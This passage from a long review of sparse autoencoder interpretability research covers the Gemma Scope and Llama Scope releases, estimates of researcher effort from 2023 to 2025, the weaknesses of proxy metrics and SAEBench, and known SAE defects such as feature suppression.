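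The latents also varied in how interpretable they were. OpenAI's public announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), described them as "oft-interpretable". The paper itself reported that a large fraction of the randomly sampled activations, especially in GPT-4, were not yet adequately monosemantic. Gao and colleagues hoped that better techniques and greater scale would fix this. They had shown how to train a very large SAE with few dead latents, but left applications such as steering and anomaly detection to future work.

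### Gemma Scope

Outsiders could look at examples from the Claude and GPT-4 dictionaries but could not run experiments on the models' activations, because both companies kept the weights private. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), an announcement of July 31, instead presented the company's dictionaries as a resource for safety researchers. The paper by Lieberum and colleagues followed in August. The dictionaries came from work toward the two main goals that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given in a 2024 progress update: scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on SAEs.

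The team trained SAEs at three sites in each layer: the output of the attention heads (which move information between tokens), the output of the layer's block of neurons, and the residual stream. It covered all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of the 9B model, with two dictionary sizes at each site, for a total of 408 dictionaries. It also trained larger dictionaries at selected layers, along with a few SAEs for the 27B model and a few for a version of the 9B model trained to follow instructions. The release contained more than 2,000 SAEs, counting versions with different sparsity levels.

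Full coverage matters for tracing how a model computes something because a computation can pass through many layers. Earlier large-scale work had usually covered only one. To cover every layer, Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% of the compute that had gone into training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and stored about 20 pebibytes (roughly 20 million gibibytes) of activations. The 8 billion activation vectors from one site in the 9B model took up about 100 tebibytes. Storing them was still at least ten times cheaper than rerunning the model each time someone wanted to train another SAE on them.

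Gemma Scope showed that a team could apply the method throughout a modern model. SAEs trained on the base 9B model also worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned version, judged by how much they harmed its predictions. But Lieberum and colleagues wrote that there was no consensus on how to measure the quality of an SAE or its latents. Their preferred design, JumpReLU, had a slightly better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than other designs, yet human raters found its latents no easier to interpret.

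The paper listed the usefulness of SAEs as an open problem. Lieberum and colleagues invited others to use the dictionaries on real-world tasks, such as detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and to compare the results with "fair baselines". They also asked whether SAEs find a model's true concepts at all. The team had already done a little work on usefulness. Its progress update reported that steering vectors built from SAE latents did better than ordinary ones in some cases, but that the team struggled to match ordinary ones in others. The large investment in training therefore came before anyone had systematically tested whether the dictionaries did a practical job better than tools that needed less compute.

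### A hurdle cleared

The Google DeepMind team later wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had hoped SAEs would provide an interpretable representation of any activation. Looking back, the team thought the field had cleared some basic hurdles, such as showing that nothing broke on the largest models, but that the team itself had learned little either way about its main question in the first six months after "Towards Monosemanticity".

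Those six months ended in April 2024, before any of the three releases, but the team's explanation applies to much of that year. The team had been measuring progress by the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and could not say how a lower but still substantial reconstruction error would affect anything people wanted to do with an SAE.

Scaling to large models mattered because SAEs that produced gibberish on Claude or GPT-4 would have been little use for the models that worried safety researchers most. But scaling smoothly was weak evidence that an SAE had recovered a model's own concepts, since one that merely sorted activations into readable groups of no particular use could also do so. The clamping experiments were better evidence because they showed that some latents affected behaviour as their descriptions implied, though they left open whether a simpler method could have done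 the same.

### Why released dictionaries lowered the cost of entry

Training one SAE was within reach of a university group. Lieberum and colleagues reported that eight of Google's older TPUv3 chips could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds for an SAE with 131,072 latents. At that speed, training on the 8 billion activations they used would take about a day. But a group would also have to generate and store the activations, find settings that worked, and repeat the process for other layers and levels of sparsity. Probes and steering vectors had required far less work and computation, and Lieberum and colleagues thought the expense of SAEs was limiting what researchers outside industry could attempt.

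Once the weights were public, other researchers could download a dictionary instead of training one, and run it alongside Gemma 2 2B with little more compute than the model itself needed. Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* advertised an interactive site, Neuronpedia, where people could explore the latents without writing code. Shared dictionaries also made results easier to compare because two groups could study the same latents, though any defects in those latents would affect both groups' results.

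He, Shu and colleagues (2024) also released *Llama Scope*, a set of 256 SAEs covering every layer of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, with about 32,000 or 128,000 latents each. They said one aim was to spare other researchers redundant training. Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* in December 2025, months after it had made SAE research a lower priority.

Because the dictionaries were free, researchers with a few months and a modest budget had to justify only the time they spent using an SAE, not the cost of training one. This made it easier to start projects for which an SAE was not obviously the best tool. It also made it much cheaper to test SAEs against probes and other baselines on the same model.

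## How much research effort followed, and through which channels

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues wrote that they and much of the interpretability community had put a lot of energy into SAEs. Nobody recorded how much, so any figure has to rely on patchy data about team sizes, fellowship projects, forum posts and paper counts. A rough estimate is 400 to 2,000 researcher-months between October 2023 and March 2025. Even the low figure is large for a field that had perhaps 50 full-time positions in the middle of that period. Free SAE dictionaries made it easier to join in, but a few laboratory teams often chose the topic, and their choice spread through the people they mentored and hired.

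### Laboratory teams

The figure of 50 positions comes from Anthropic's April 2024 research notes, *Circuits Updates*. Anthropic's own interpretability team had 17 people, about a third of the total. It had hired ten people in 2023 and expected to keep growing substantially into 2025. Its three main groups worked on dictionary learning, attention, and circuits (the chains of components through which a model computes something). Four of the eight new notes were about dictionary learning, covering scaling laws, training settings, the effect of latents on a model's predictions, and an idea for a new training loss. SAEs probably played a larger role than the division into three groups suggests, because people at Anthropic had also begun to build circuits out of SAE latents.

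Google DeepMind's team was smaller and more concentrated on SAEs. Both of its main goals concerned SAEs, as did six of the seven notes in its update from the same month. The seventh was about software for looking inside models. *GDM Interp Progress Updates* lists seven authors. OpenAI also put people on the method. The paper by Gao and colleagues has nine authors, though an author list doesn't show how much time each person spent.

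The laboratories followed each other's work closely and repeated some of it. In January 2024, Anthropic suggested "ghost grads", an extra term in the training loss meant to revive dead latents. By April, Google DeepMind had found that this did worse than the older method of resetting dead latents, and had developed a correction that made it competitive. Anthropic, meanwhile, had changed its training set-up so that fewer than 1% of latents died, and had stopped using either method. Such detours are normal for a young technique. The work was skilled and made training more reliable, but, like most of DeepMind's notes that month, it dealt with SAEs themselves rather than with anything people wanted to use them for.

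Researchers also moved between groups. Cunningham, first author of the 2023 paper on the Pythia models, was contributing to Anthropic's notes by April 2024. Callum McDougall, who posted a set of SAE exercises on LessWrong in November 2023, was one of the eight authors who reported DeepMind's negative results in March 2025.

### Fellowships

Fellowships brought many more people to work on the laboratories' research agenda. The best-documented case is MATS, a programme that places people entering AI safety research with experienced mentors. Its summer 2024 cohort had about 90 scholars and 40 mentors, and the main research phase, in Berkeley, lasted ten weeks.

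MATS lists 35 research outputs for that cohort. Judging by titles and abstracts, 11 of them (31%) study SAEs or use them as a main tool. Sixteen scholars, about 18% of the cohort, are named on these 11. The list may not be complete, and some of the papers probably took more than one summer. Even so, this is a large share for a single technique in a programme that also covered governance, dangerous-capability tests, jailbreaks and much else.

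Three of the 11 outputs proposed new SAE designs. Four proposed ways to judge SAEs or questioned what they find, and the other four applied them, for example to explain why a model produces made-up facts about unfamiliar people. The scholars Eoin Farrell and Yeu-Tong Lau used SAEs to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model and compared the result with an existing technique. So the channel that brought people into SAE research also produced some early tests of SAEs.

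Seven of the 11 papers had Neel Nanda, who by then led DeepMind's interpretability team, or his colleague Arthur Conmy as a co-author. Both were mentors that summer, a few months after their team had announced its two goals. Thirteen of the 16 scholars worked on at least one of these seven papers, nearly twice the number of people who signed the team's April update. The team's priorities therefore influenced far more people than its size suggests. But applicants who already wanted to work on SAEs had good reason to choose these mentors, so the influence may have run in both directions.

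*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for SAEs, had 15 authors, including five of the same 16 scholars as well as Nanda and Conmy.

### Shared tools and new organisations

Most of the common tools appeared within a few months of each other, according to announcements on LessWrong. In February 2024, Joseph Bloom released SAEs for the residual stream at every layer of GPT-2 small, an old and very small OpenAI model. Neuronpedia, the website for browsing latents, was announced on March 25, and SAE-VIS, a tool for displaying them, on March 31. In July, the open research group EleutherAI released code for automated interpretation. By August, a post had explained how to train an SAE in under 30 minutes on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

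SAELens, an open-source library for training and running SAEs, helped make methods developed at companies available to everyone else. In January 2025, Anthropic described how it trained JumpReLU SAEs but gave no sample code. By October, anyone could use the method through SAELens.

Researchers also published plenty of suggestions about what to work on. The LessWrong announcement of Cunningham and colleagues' paper in September 2023 came with a list of future work. In July 2024, the interpretability team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, posted more than 45 project ideas in mechanistic interpretability, and Nanda posted an annotated reading list.

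New organisations also took up the work. A summer 2024 MATS scholar co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools. The company Goodfire offered outsiders a way to steer Meta's Llama models, and one team wrote about it on LessWrong in May 2025. Goodfire also recruited Sharkey, who had led the first SAE report at Conjecture. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda said the field had successful start-ups with a good chance of finding a product. The money these organisations raised would be a poor measure of SAE research, because it also pays for engineering, business costs and other interpretability methods.

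### Counting posts and papers

LessWrong's index of posts tagged "Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)" is the best record of activity over time. In late April 2026, it listed 177 posts, the earliest from December 2022.

| Year | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 19 |
| 2024 | 18 | 24 | 39 | 24 | 105 |
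| 2025 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 42 |
| 2026 | 7 | 3 (to late April) | | | 10 |

The number of posts grew more than fivefold between 2023 and 2024. Gemma Scope was released on 31 July 2024, during the busiest quarter. By then, 17 of that quarter's 39 posts had appeared, so the release did not start the surge, though it may have sustained it.

Post counts are a rough measure of research effort. A one-minute link to a paper counts as much as a research report that takes 38 minutes to read, and DeepMind's April 2024 update counts twice because the team posted a summary and a full version. Users apply the tags by hand, so some SAE posts will lack one, and some tagged posts have little to do with SAEs, such as "LLMs are likely not conscious". Late tagging, which would make recent quarters look emptier than they were, doesn't seem to be a serious problem. A copy of LessWrong's index that ends in November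 2024 has 117 posts, and the 2026 version has the same number for the same period, so users added few or no older posts in the meantime.

Paper counts vary enormously by source. In April 2025, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched for "mechanistic interpretability" in Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. LessWrong had more than four times as many posts about SAEs alone in 2024, so Scopus clearly missed most of what the field was writing. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as the year before, which implies about 27 in 2024. Neither count separates SAEs from other methods.

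The same problem affects a much larger count from 2026, in which a language model read the title and abstract of every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. It classed 2,328 of 55,794 papers as AI safety research and put 657 of these under interpretability, the largest of 17 subfields. This confirms that interpretability is a big part of academic safety research, but the 657 papers cover every kind of interpretability and include work from before anyone trained SAEs on language models. The count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much of the early SAE work appeared. The MATS share of 31% can't be applied to the 657 either, because it is a share of all the outputs of one cohort, not of interpretability papers.

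There seems to be no published quarterly count of SAE preprints. The closest substitute is the set of 138 studies that Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed in October 2026. That set is a minimum for the whole literature, because it covers only SAEs in natural language processing and related speech and image work, and only studies that met the reviewers' selection criteria.

### An estimate in researcher-months

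The following estimate covers the 18 months from October 2023, when "Towards Monosemanticity" appeared, to March 2025. For full-time staff, it multiplies the number of people by the number of months and the share of their time spent on SAEs. It then adds MATS scholars and everyone else.

| Group | Low assumptions | Researcher-months | High assumptions | Researcher-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time interpretability staff | 50 people for 18 months, one-third of their time | 300 | 100 people for 18 months, two-thirds of their time | 1,200 |
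| MATS scholars | 16 people for 2.3 months | 37 | 48 people for 6 months | 288 |
| Other researchers | 66 projects of 1 month | 66 | 132 projects of 4 months | 528 |
| Total | | about 400 | | about 2,000 |

The number of staff is the most important input. The low case uses Anthropic's figure of 50 for the whole period. The high case doubles that figure because the field was growing quickly. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours later said the field had grown in five years from a handful of people to potentially hundreds, but that includes anyone involved, not only people with full-time positions.

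The share of time spent on SAEs is a judgement. One-third matches the proportion of Anthropic's main teams that worked on dictionary learning and is close to the SAE share of MATS outputs. Two-thirds would mean that most laboratories were more like DeepMind, where SAEs were the main goal. With 50 staff, raising the share from one-third to two-thirds adds 300 researcher-months, as does doubling the staff while keeping the share at one-third.

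For MATS, the low case includes only the scholars named on SAE outputs from summer 2024, each working for the ten-week research phase. The high case assumes three such cohorts, with each scholar working for a total of about six months.

The last row is the weakest estimate. LessWrong's index has 132 posts from these 18 months. The low case assumes that half of them came from people outside the first two groups and took one researcher-month each. The high case uses 132 projects of four researcher-months each, assuming that academic papers missing from the index roughly offset the posts by laboratory staff and scholars. The whole calculation leaves out computing costs, which were high for projects such as Gemma Scope.

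That range equals about 35 to 170 researcher-years. The low figure is equivalent to all 50 people in Anthropic's estimate working on nothing else for eight months. A practical test could be small by comparison. If Farrell and Lau spent the ten weeks of their fellowship on removing knowledge with SAEs, that was about 5 researcher-months, or roughly 1% of the low total. A more thorough comparison would take more work, and mentors' time would add to it, but the field could have run several such tests early on without giving up much other SAE work.

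### Output after March 2025

The index has 105 LessWrong posts from the 12 months to the end of March 2025 and 31 from the next 12, a drop of 70%. DeepMind's announcement of March 26 cannot have caused all of the drop, because the quarterly count had already fallen from 39 to 18. Readers seem to have lost interest too. In late April 2026, seven of that year's ten posts had fewer than ten points from readers' votes.

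In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga recalled that interpretability researchers had been really excited about SAEs in 2023 and especially in 2024. People now told him that SAEs don't work, which he considered an overcorrection.

The academic literature kept growing. In their main text, Lamsiyah and colleagues cite about 17 works from 2024, 43 from 2025 and 49 from 2026, with more than two months of 2026 still to come. These counts are only a rough guide to the trend, because a few of the works are not SAE papers and reviewers tend to favour recent work.

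Publication dates also lag behind the research. A paper on a defect called feature absorption was on LessWrong in September 2024 but appeared in the NeurIPS proceedings for 2025. Some of the growth in 2025 and even 2026 must therefore come from projects that began during the boom. But lag cannot explain all of it, because at least seven of the preprints that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite came out between April and September 2026, more than a year after DeepMind's announcement. They include work on backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), on detecting made-up answers, and on how rewording a search query changes the results.

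New designs also keep appearing. In May, *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) proposed an SAE that varies the number of active latents from one input to the next. The paper described SAEs as an important tool for both language and vision models. In November, *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) used SAEs to interpret systems that search medical literature.

The producers of SAE research have changed more than its volume. In 2024, much of the visible work came from AI safety laboratories, their fellows, and independent researchers who posted on LessWrong. By 2026, more of it appeared at mainstream conferences on language processing and machine learning, and many of the papers used SAEs as a tool for another purpose, such as selecting training data or improving document search. The review by Lamsiyah and colleagues came from a computer science department in Luxembourg. Safety research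 as a whole has spread similarly. In the 2026 count of conference papers, known safety organisations or funders had backed five of the nine safety papers from 2019, but only 150 of the 954 from 2026 whose full text was available.

But the safety community is still working on SAEs. At least three of the SAE posts on LessWrong from the second half of 2025 came out of a later MATS cohort. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a June note from its fellowship programme on SAEs that average a model's activity over a turn of conversation. The most popular of the ten LessWrong posts on SAEs from early 2026, by David Chanin, was about letting Claude research improvements to SAEs autonomously. If AI systems take over more of this work, researcher-months will become a less useful measure of effort.

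## How progress was measured without knowing the true features

Much of the effort went into building better SAEs, so researchers needed a way to compare them. People can test an image classifier by labeling some images and counting its mistakes. Testing an SAE the same way would require a list of the model's features to compare its latents with. Nobody has such a list, so researchers relied on proxy metrics, which a program can compute for any SAE. These scores kept improving through 2024, but a better score meant only that an SAE did its training task better or that its latents were easier to describe. The field could therefore improve its scores for a year without learning whether SAEs were useful.

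A few projects tested SAEs in settings where researchers knew which features to expect. A network that plays chess or Othello has to keep track of the board, so researchers can list facts it should represent, such as a knight on F3. In 2024, a team led by Adam Karvonen scored SAEs against such lists. Makelov and colleagues instead built a reference dictionary from labels for one well-studied behaviour of GPT-2 small. When Karvonen and colleagues later presented SAEBench, they noted that the board-game scores don't apply to language models and that a labelled dictionary requires detailed knowledge of each task.

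### What each score rewards

The main comparison plots reconstruction error against L0, the number of active latents. One design beats another if it reconstructs activations more accurately at the same L0. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) argued that both measures matter because an SAE has to represent activations faithfully to be useful for downstream tasks, and sparsely to be interpretable.

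Sparsity and accurate reconstruction are reasonable requirements, but meeting them isn't enough. Gao and colleagues imagined an infinitely wide SAE that would meet both perfectly and explain nothing. In real SAEs, training for sparsity can make latents harder to interpret, through a defect called feature absorption. Karvonen and colleagues concluded that a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction was necessary but not sufficient.

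Loss recovered measures how well the language model still works when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations:

loss recovered = (H₀ − H_SAE) / (H₀ − H_normal)

H_normal is the model's usual prediction loss, H_SAE is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and H₀ is the loss when the activations at that point are set to zero. Suppose the usual loss is 2 and zeroing the activations raises it to 12. An SAE that raises the loss to 2.2 then scores 98%, although an increase of 0.2 can be a serious loss of ability. This is how the GPT-4 SAE could score so well while making the model much weaker. The measure also depends only on the sum of the latents, not on the individual latents, so an exact copy of the activations would score 100% without breaking them into parts.

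Automated interpretation scores individual latents by how well their firing can be predicted from a short description. In SAEBench's version, a language model describes a latent and then judges which of 14 texts make it fire. Four of the texts do, and the other ten are random. If none of the random texts activates the latent, always answering "no" would score 71%, so a score of 84% is less impressive than it sounds. The test also can't show whether the model being studied uses the latent. A latent that fires on a single word is among the easiest to describe, so a high average may reflect very simple latents.

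Interpretability scores were closer to measuring what people wanted from SAEs, but they did not reliably distinguish one design from another. According to Karvonen and colleagues, papers on new designs usually presented sparsity and reconstruction as their main results, while their interpretability results were often inconclusive or secondary.

### The 2024 race for better reconstruction

The sparsity penalty in the original ReLU design was known to cause shrinkage, which weakens latents that should be fully active. Discussions of this flaw inspired the Gated SAE, which *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Smith and colleagues) introduced in April 2024. Other designs followed quickly.

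| Design | Paper | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | April 2024 | Separates the decision about which latents fire from the estimate of how strongly they fire |
| TopK | June 2024 | Keeps the k strongest latents on each token |
| JumpReLU | July 2024 | Gives each latent a learned threshold, and penalises L0 directly |
| BatchTopK | December 2024 | Keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch, so some tokens can use more than others |

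The JumpReLU paper reported that its SAEs reconstructed Gemma 2 9B activations better than Gated and TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues list ten new designs from 2024 and write that the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction guided most of them.

The newer designs scored better by the field's own measure. When Karvonen and colleagues trained seven designs on the same data from Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK had the best trade-off at an L0 below 100, followed by TopK, JumpReLU and Gated, with the original ReLU design last. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most of the newer designs were about equal. Fixing shrinkage also made sense, because a latent's strength is part of what people want to read from it. But nobody knew how much a given drop in reconstruction error would help with any practical task.

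### SAEBench

SAEBench was an attempt to measure more of what people wanted from SAEs. A first version went online in December 2024, and the paper followed in March 2025. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and scored them on eight metrics. Two were loss recovered and automated interpretation, and another measured feature absorption. The other five tested whether latents isolate particular concepts:

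- **Sparse probing:** how well a classifier can detect a labelled concept, such as a profession or a language, from only one or a few latents.
- **RAVEL:** whether editing latents can change one fact and leave others alone, for example making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR):** whether deleting a few latents stops a biased classifier from using gender to guess someone's profession.
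- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP):** whether deleting the latents for one category harms the classifier for that category and no others.
- **Unlearning:** whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biological knowledge and spares other knowledge.

The usual scores predicted the other metrics poorly. In the L0 range that most researchers use, Matryoshka SAEs, a nested design from December 2024, did best on five of the eight metrics, although they reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. The ReLU design had the worst reconstruction, but its largest dictionaries gave the best single-latent probing results when L0 was above 200.

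As dictionaries grew, the usual scores, for loss recovered and automated interpretation, generally improved. But absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and SCR scores fell for most designs. A team that looked only at the usual scores would have seen progress while its latents became worse at isolating concepts.

These results came mainly from one layer of one small model, and the Matryoshka advantage on SCR did not appear in the even smaller Pythia-160M. SAEBench also compared SAEs with each other, so a high rank did not show that an SAE was worth using. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks, but kept those tasks because they covered different aspects of SAE quality.

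### Interpretable latents from random transformers

Another way to check a metric is to apply it to a model that has learned nothing. If automated interpretation detects learned concepts, its scores should fall sharply for such a model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, the retitled version of their paper on random transformers, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

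"Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers" compared each trained model with its untrained starting point and with copies whose weights were replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a control, it also tested the trained model with fresh noise in place of every token, so a repeated word produced a different input each time. For 100 latents per SAE, a language model then used a description of each latent to judge whether the right tokens were highlighted in a text.

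In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the two versions was wider in small models, which fits the clear difference that had reassured people in 2023, when Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model.

A likely reason is that text has structure before any model processes it. Even a random network turns each word into a consistent pattern, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word, and a language model can easily describe that latent. To check for this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if latents were becoming more abstract. In random models, latents mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The SAE latents therefore did differ between trained and random models,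 but the average interpretability score did not reflect the difference.

Loss recovered is not a useful measure for a model with random weights, because such a model predicts text very badly with or without an SAE. Heap and colleagues recommended routinely using random models as controls. This would have been practical much earlier, since it mostly requires training one more SAE.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

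Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. One version had a frozen decoder, so every latent kept a random direction throughout training. Another had a frozen encoder, so random templates largely determined when each latent fired. In a third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, directions could move a little but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

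Taking the best of these for each test, the randomised SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretation, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, as measured by RAVEL. The separate results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B show more variation:

| BatchTopK version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
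|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single randomised SAE matched the trained one on everything. The closest interpretability and editing results both used the soft-frozen decoder, which is only partly random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to something it has learned, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder was also free to learn, and it determines when a latent fires, which is what automated interpretation measures. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

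Fully trained SAEs did perform significantly better than randomised ones in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on editing, across two models and three layers. But the differences were often small, and scores on some tests barely changed even when the SAE changed a lot. At a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, for example, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing. On sparse probing, where chance is 0.50, Karvonen and colleagues got 0.65 from single coordinates of the residual stream, without an SAE, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the layer used for the table above. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that size explains much of the frozen SAEs' success, because some of their tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by luck.

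Their artificial data allowed a more direct test, because they knew the true features. In the version described earlier, where some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered far more features than the other three designs, although all four reconstructed the data about equally well. In an easier version, where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of 3,200 despite explaining about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK had the best reconstruction at low L0 in SAEBench, so the usual metric would have been a bad guide here. But TopK's success did not carry over to language models, where its randomised versions again came close to the trained one.

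### The 2026 audit of SAEBench

In May 2026, David Chanin, who had helped build SAEBench, audited six of its evaluations in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Chanin tested whether each score stayed stable across reruns, rose as an SAE trained, could distinguish between different SAEs, and agreed with the truth on artificial data.

SCR and TPP failed as measures of progress because their scores could fall as an SAE trained. With 50 or more latents deleted, TPP scores fell for every SAE Chanin tested, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. SCR scores fell for two of four SAEs, even at the standard setting of ten deleted latents.

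Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the artificial data, which had 16,384 known features, and added an "oracle" whose latents were true features by construction. At the standard setting, TPP had almost no correlation with how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones. The oracle scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents deleted, better SAEs tended to score *lower* on SCR, with a rank correlation of −0.64.

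These failures weaken part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, because SCR and TPP were two of the five metrics on which they had done best. But the failures don't make the older proxies more reliable. The ReLU design, for example, still did well on probing despite a poor reconstruction score.

Sparse probing was the most reliable test, particularly in a later variant, sae-probes, which uses 113 data sets instead of five. When Chanin reran tests on one SAE with different random seeds, the standard deviation of the sae-probes score was about 0.2% of its average, compared with 23% for TPP with 50 latents deleted. The original single-latent probing test was noisier. With one run per SAE, it can reliably separate two SAEs only if their scores differ by at least about 0.035, slightly more than the 0.03 difference between Korznikov's trained and frozen SAEs. Their near-tie on that test may therefore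 reflect its imprecision as much as any similarity between the SAEs.

Small design changes were hard to detect even with sae-probes. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each and computed 34 scores. Only seven distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. The ordinary error between activation and reconstruction separated them most cleanly. This helps explain why reconstruction dominated in 2024, since almost every other measure was too noisy to show clearly whether a small change had helped.

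The audit could not check automated interpretation or RAVEL against the true features, because artificial features have no meaning to describe and there was no language model to edit.

### Whether readable latents steer better

Automated interpretation could still have been a useful proxy if SAEs with more readable latents also worked better in practice. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this for steering in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* They trained 90 SAEs on three models, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity, and compared each SAE's average interpretability score with its steering score. For the steering score, a language model judged whether the steered text expressed the intended concept, followed the instructions and remained fluent.

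The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between an SAE's interpretability and its usefulness for steering was about 0.30. Kendall's tau is roughly the share of pairs that both scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The more interpretable of two SAEs was therefore also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Many latents have little effect on what a model writes, and including them might have hidden a stronger relationship. Wang and colleagues therefore selected latents that, when amplified, greatly changed the model's confidence in its next token. This roughly doubled the average steering score, but the correlation fell to about 0.08, which they could not distinguish from zero.

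The relationship was stronger among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 before selection, so interpretability may be more informative there. Steering worked poorly, with average scores below 0.2 out of 2 before selection and no higher than 0.4 afterwards. Noise in such low scores could hide part of a real relationship. The study compared whole SAEs, so the more readable latents within an SAE may still be better for steering. But the results undermine choosing an SAE for steering by its average interpretability score.

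### Bad metrics or bad SAEs?

Defenders of SAEs can reply that most of these results are evidence against the metrics rather than the SAEs, and several of the critics agree. Korznikov and colleagues say they are critiquing evaluation methods, not judging SAEs, and Heap and colleagues say their results don't imply that SAEs fail to find learned features.

The reply is right about the random transformers, since the differences in token spread suggest that many of the trained models' latents are meaningful. But the same results make high average scores much weaker evidence for SAEs. Experiments that switch off particular latents remain stronger evidence.

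The reply works less well for the artificial data, where the SAEs themselves missed features that were present. How badly they failed depends on the data, however. On Chanin's artificial model, the directions the SAEs learned had an average similarity of 0.56 to 0.79 to their closest true features, far from perfect but much better than chance. Neither data set shows how well SAEs recover the features of a real language model.

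Testing whether SAEs were useful in practice was easier than testing whether they had found the true features, because comparing an SAE with a linear probe requires labelled examples but no list of those features.

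## Known defects and when they were reported

Researchers could find specific faults in SAEs without a list of true features, and they reported many of them while the dictionaries were still growing. The table lists nine defects and one critique of the theory behind SAEs, alongside the main releases from the same months. Five of the nine defects were public before Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024. Exact dates for posts come from LessWrong's index.

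| Date | Defect or critique | Releases around the same time | State by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Splitting: one latent becomes several in a larger dictionary | "Towards Monosemanticity", which described it | Reduced, cause disputed |
| 16 February 2024 | Suppression: active latents are too weak | SAEs for GPT-2 small (2 February) | Fixed in newer designs |
| 5 March 2024 | Missing features: an SAE finds 9 of 180 facts about an Othello board | Neuronpedia (25 March) | Reduced by better training |
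| 14 March 2024 | Composed features: one latent stands for a pair | | Open |
| 29 March 2024 | Reconstruction errors do more damage than random errors of the same size | Gated SAE (April), Claude 3 Sonnet (May), GPT-4 (June) | Open |
| 2 August 2024 | Critique of the strong feature hypothesis | Gemma Scope (31 July) | Open |
| 24 August 2024 | Latents break down into smaller parts | | Open |
| 25 September 2024 | Absorption: a general latent stays silent on arbitrary cases | | Reduced by Matryoshka SAEs |
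| 7 November 2024 | Dependence on the training text | SAEBench and Matryoshka SAEs (December) | Reduced by training on relevant text |
| January 2025 | Dependence on the random seed | SAEBench paper (March) | Partly explained, not fixed |

### Suppression

Suppression, or shrinkage, follows directly from the training loss. Suppose a feature is present with strength c, no other feature is active, and one latent represents it with strength a. The loss is then

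(c − a)² + λa

Its slope with respect to a is −2(c − a) + λ, which equals zero at

a = c − λ/2

Training therefore makes every active latent too weak by λ/2. With λ = 2, a feature of strength 10 loses a tenth of its strength, one of strength 2 loses half, and one of strength 1 or less loses all of it.

*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright, 2024) derived this effect and looked for it in Pythia-70M. In five of the model's six layers, reconstructions were on average 11–16% shorter than the original activations. Wright then fine-tuned the decoders without the sparsity penalty and left the encoders unchanged, so the same latents fired. This brought reconstructions in those layers to 92–98% of full length.

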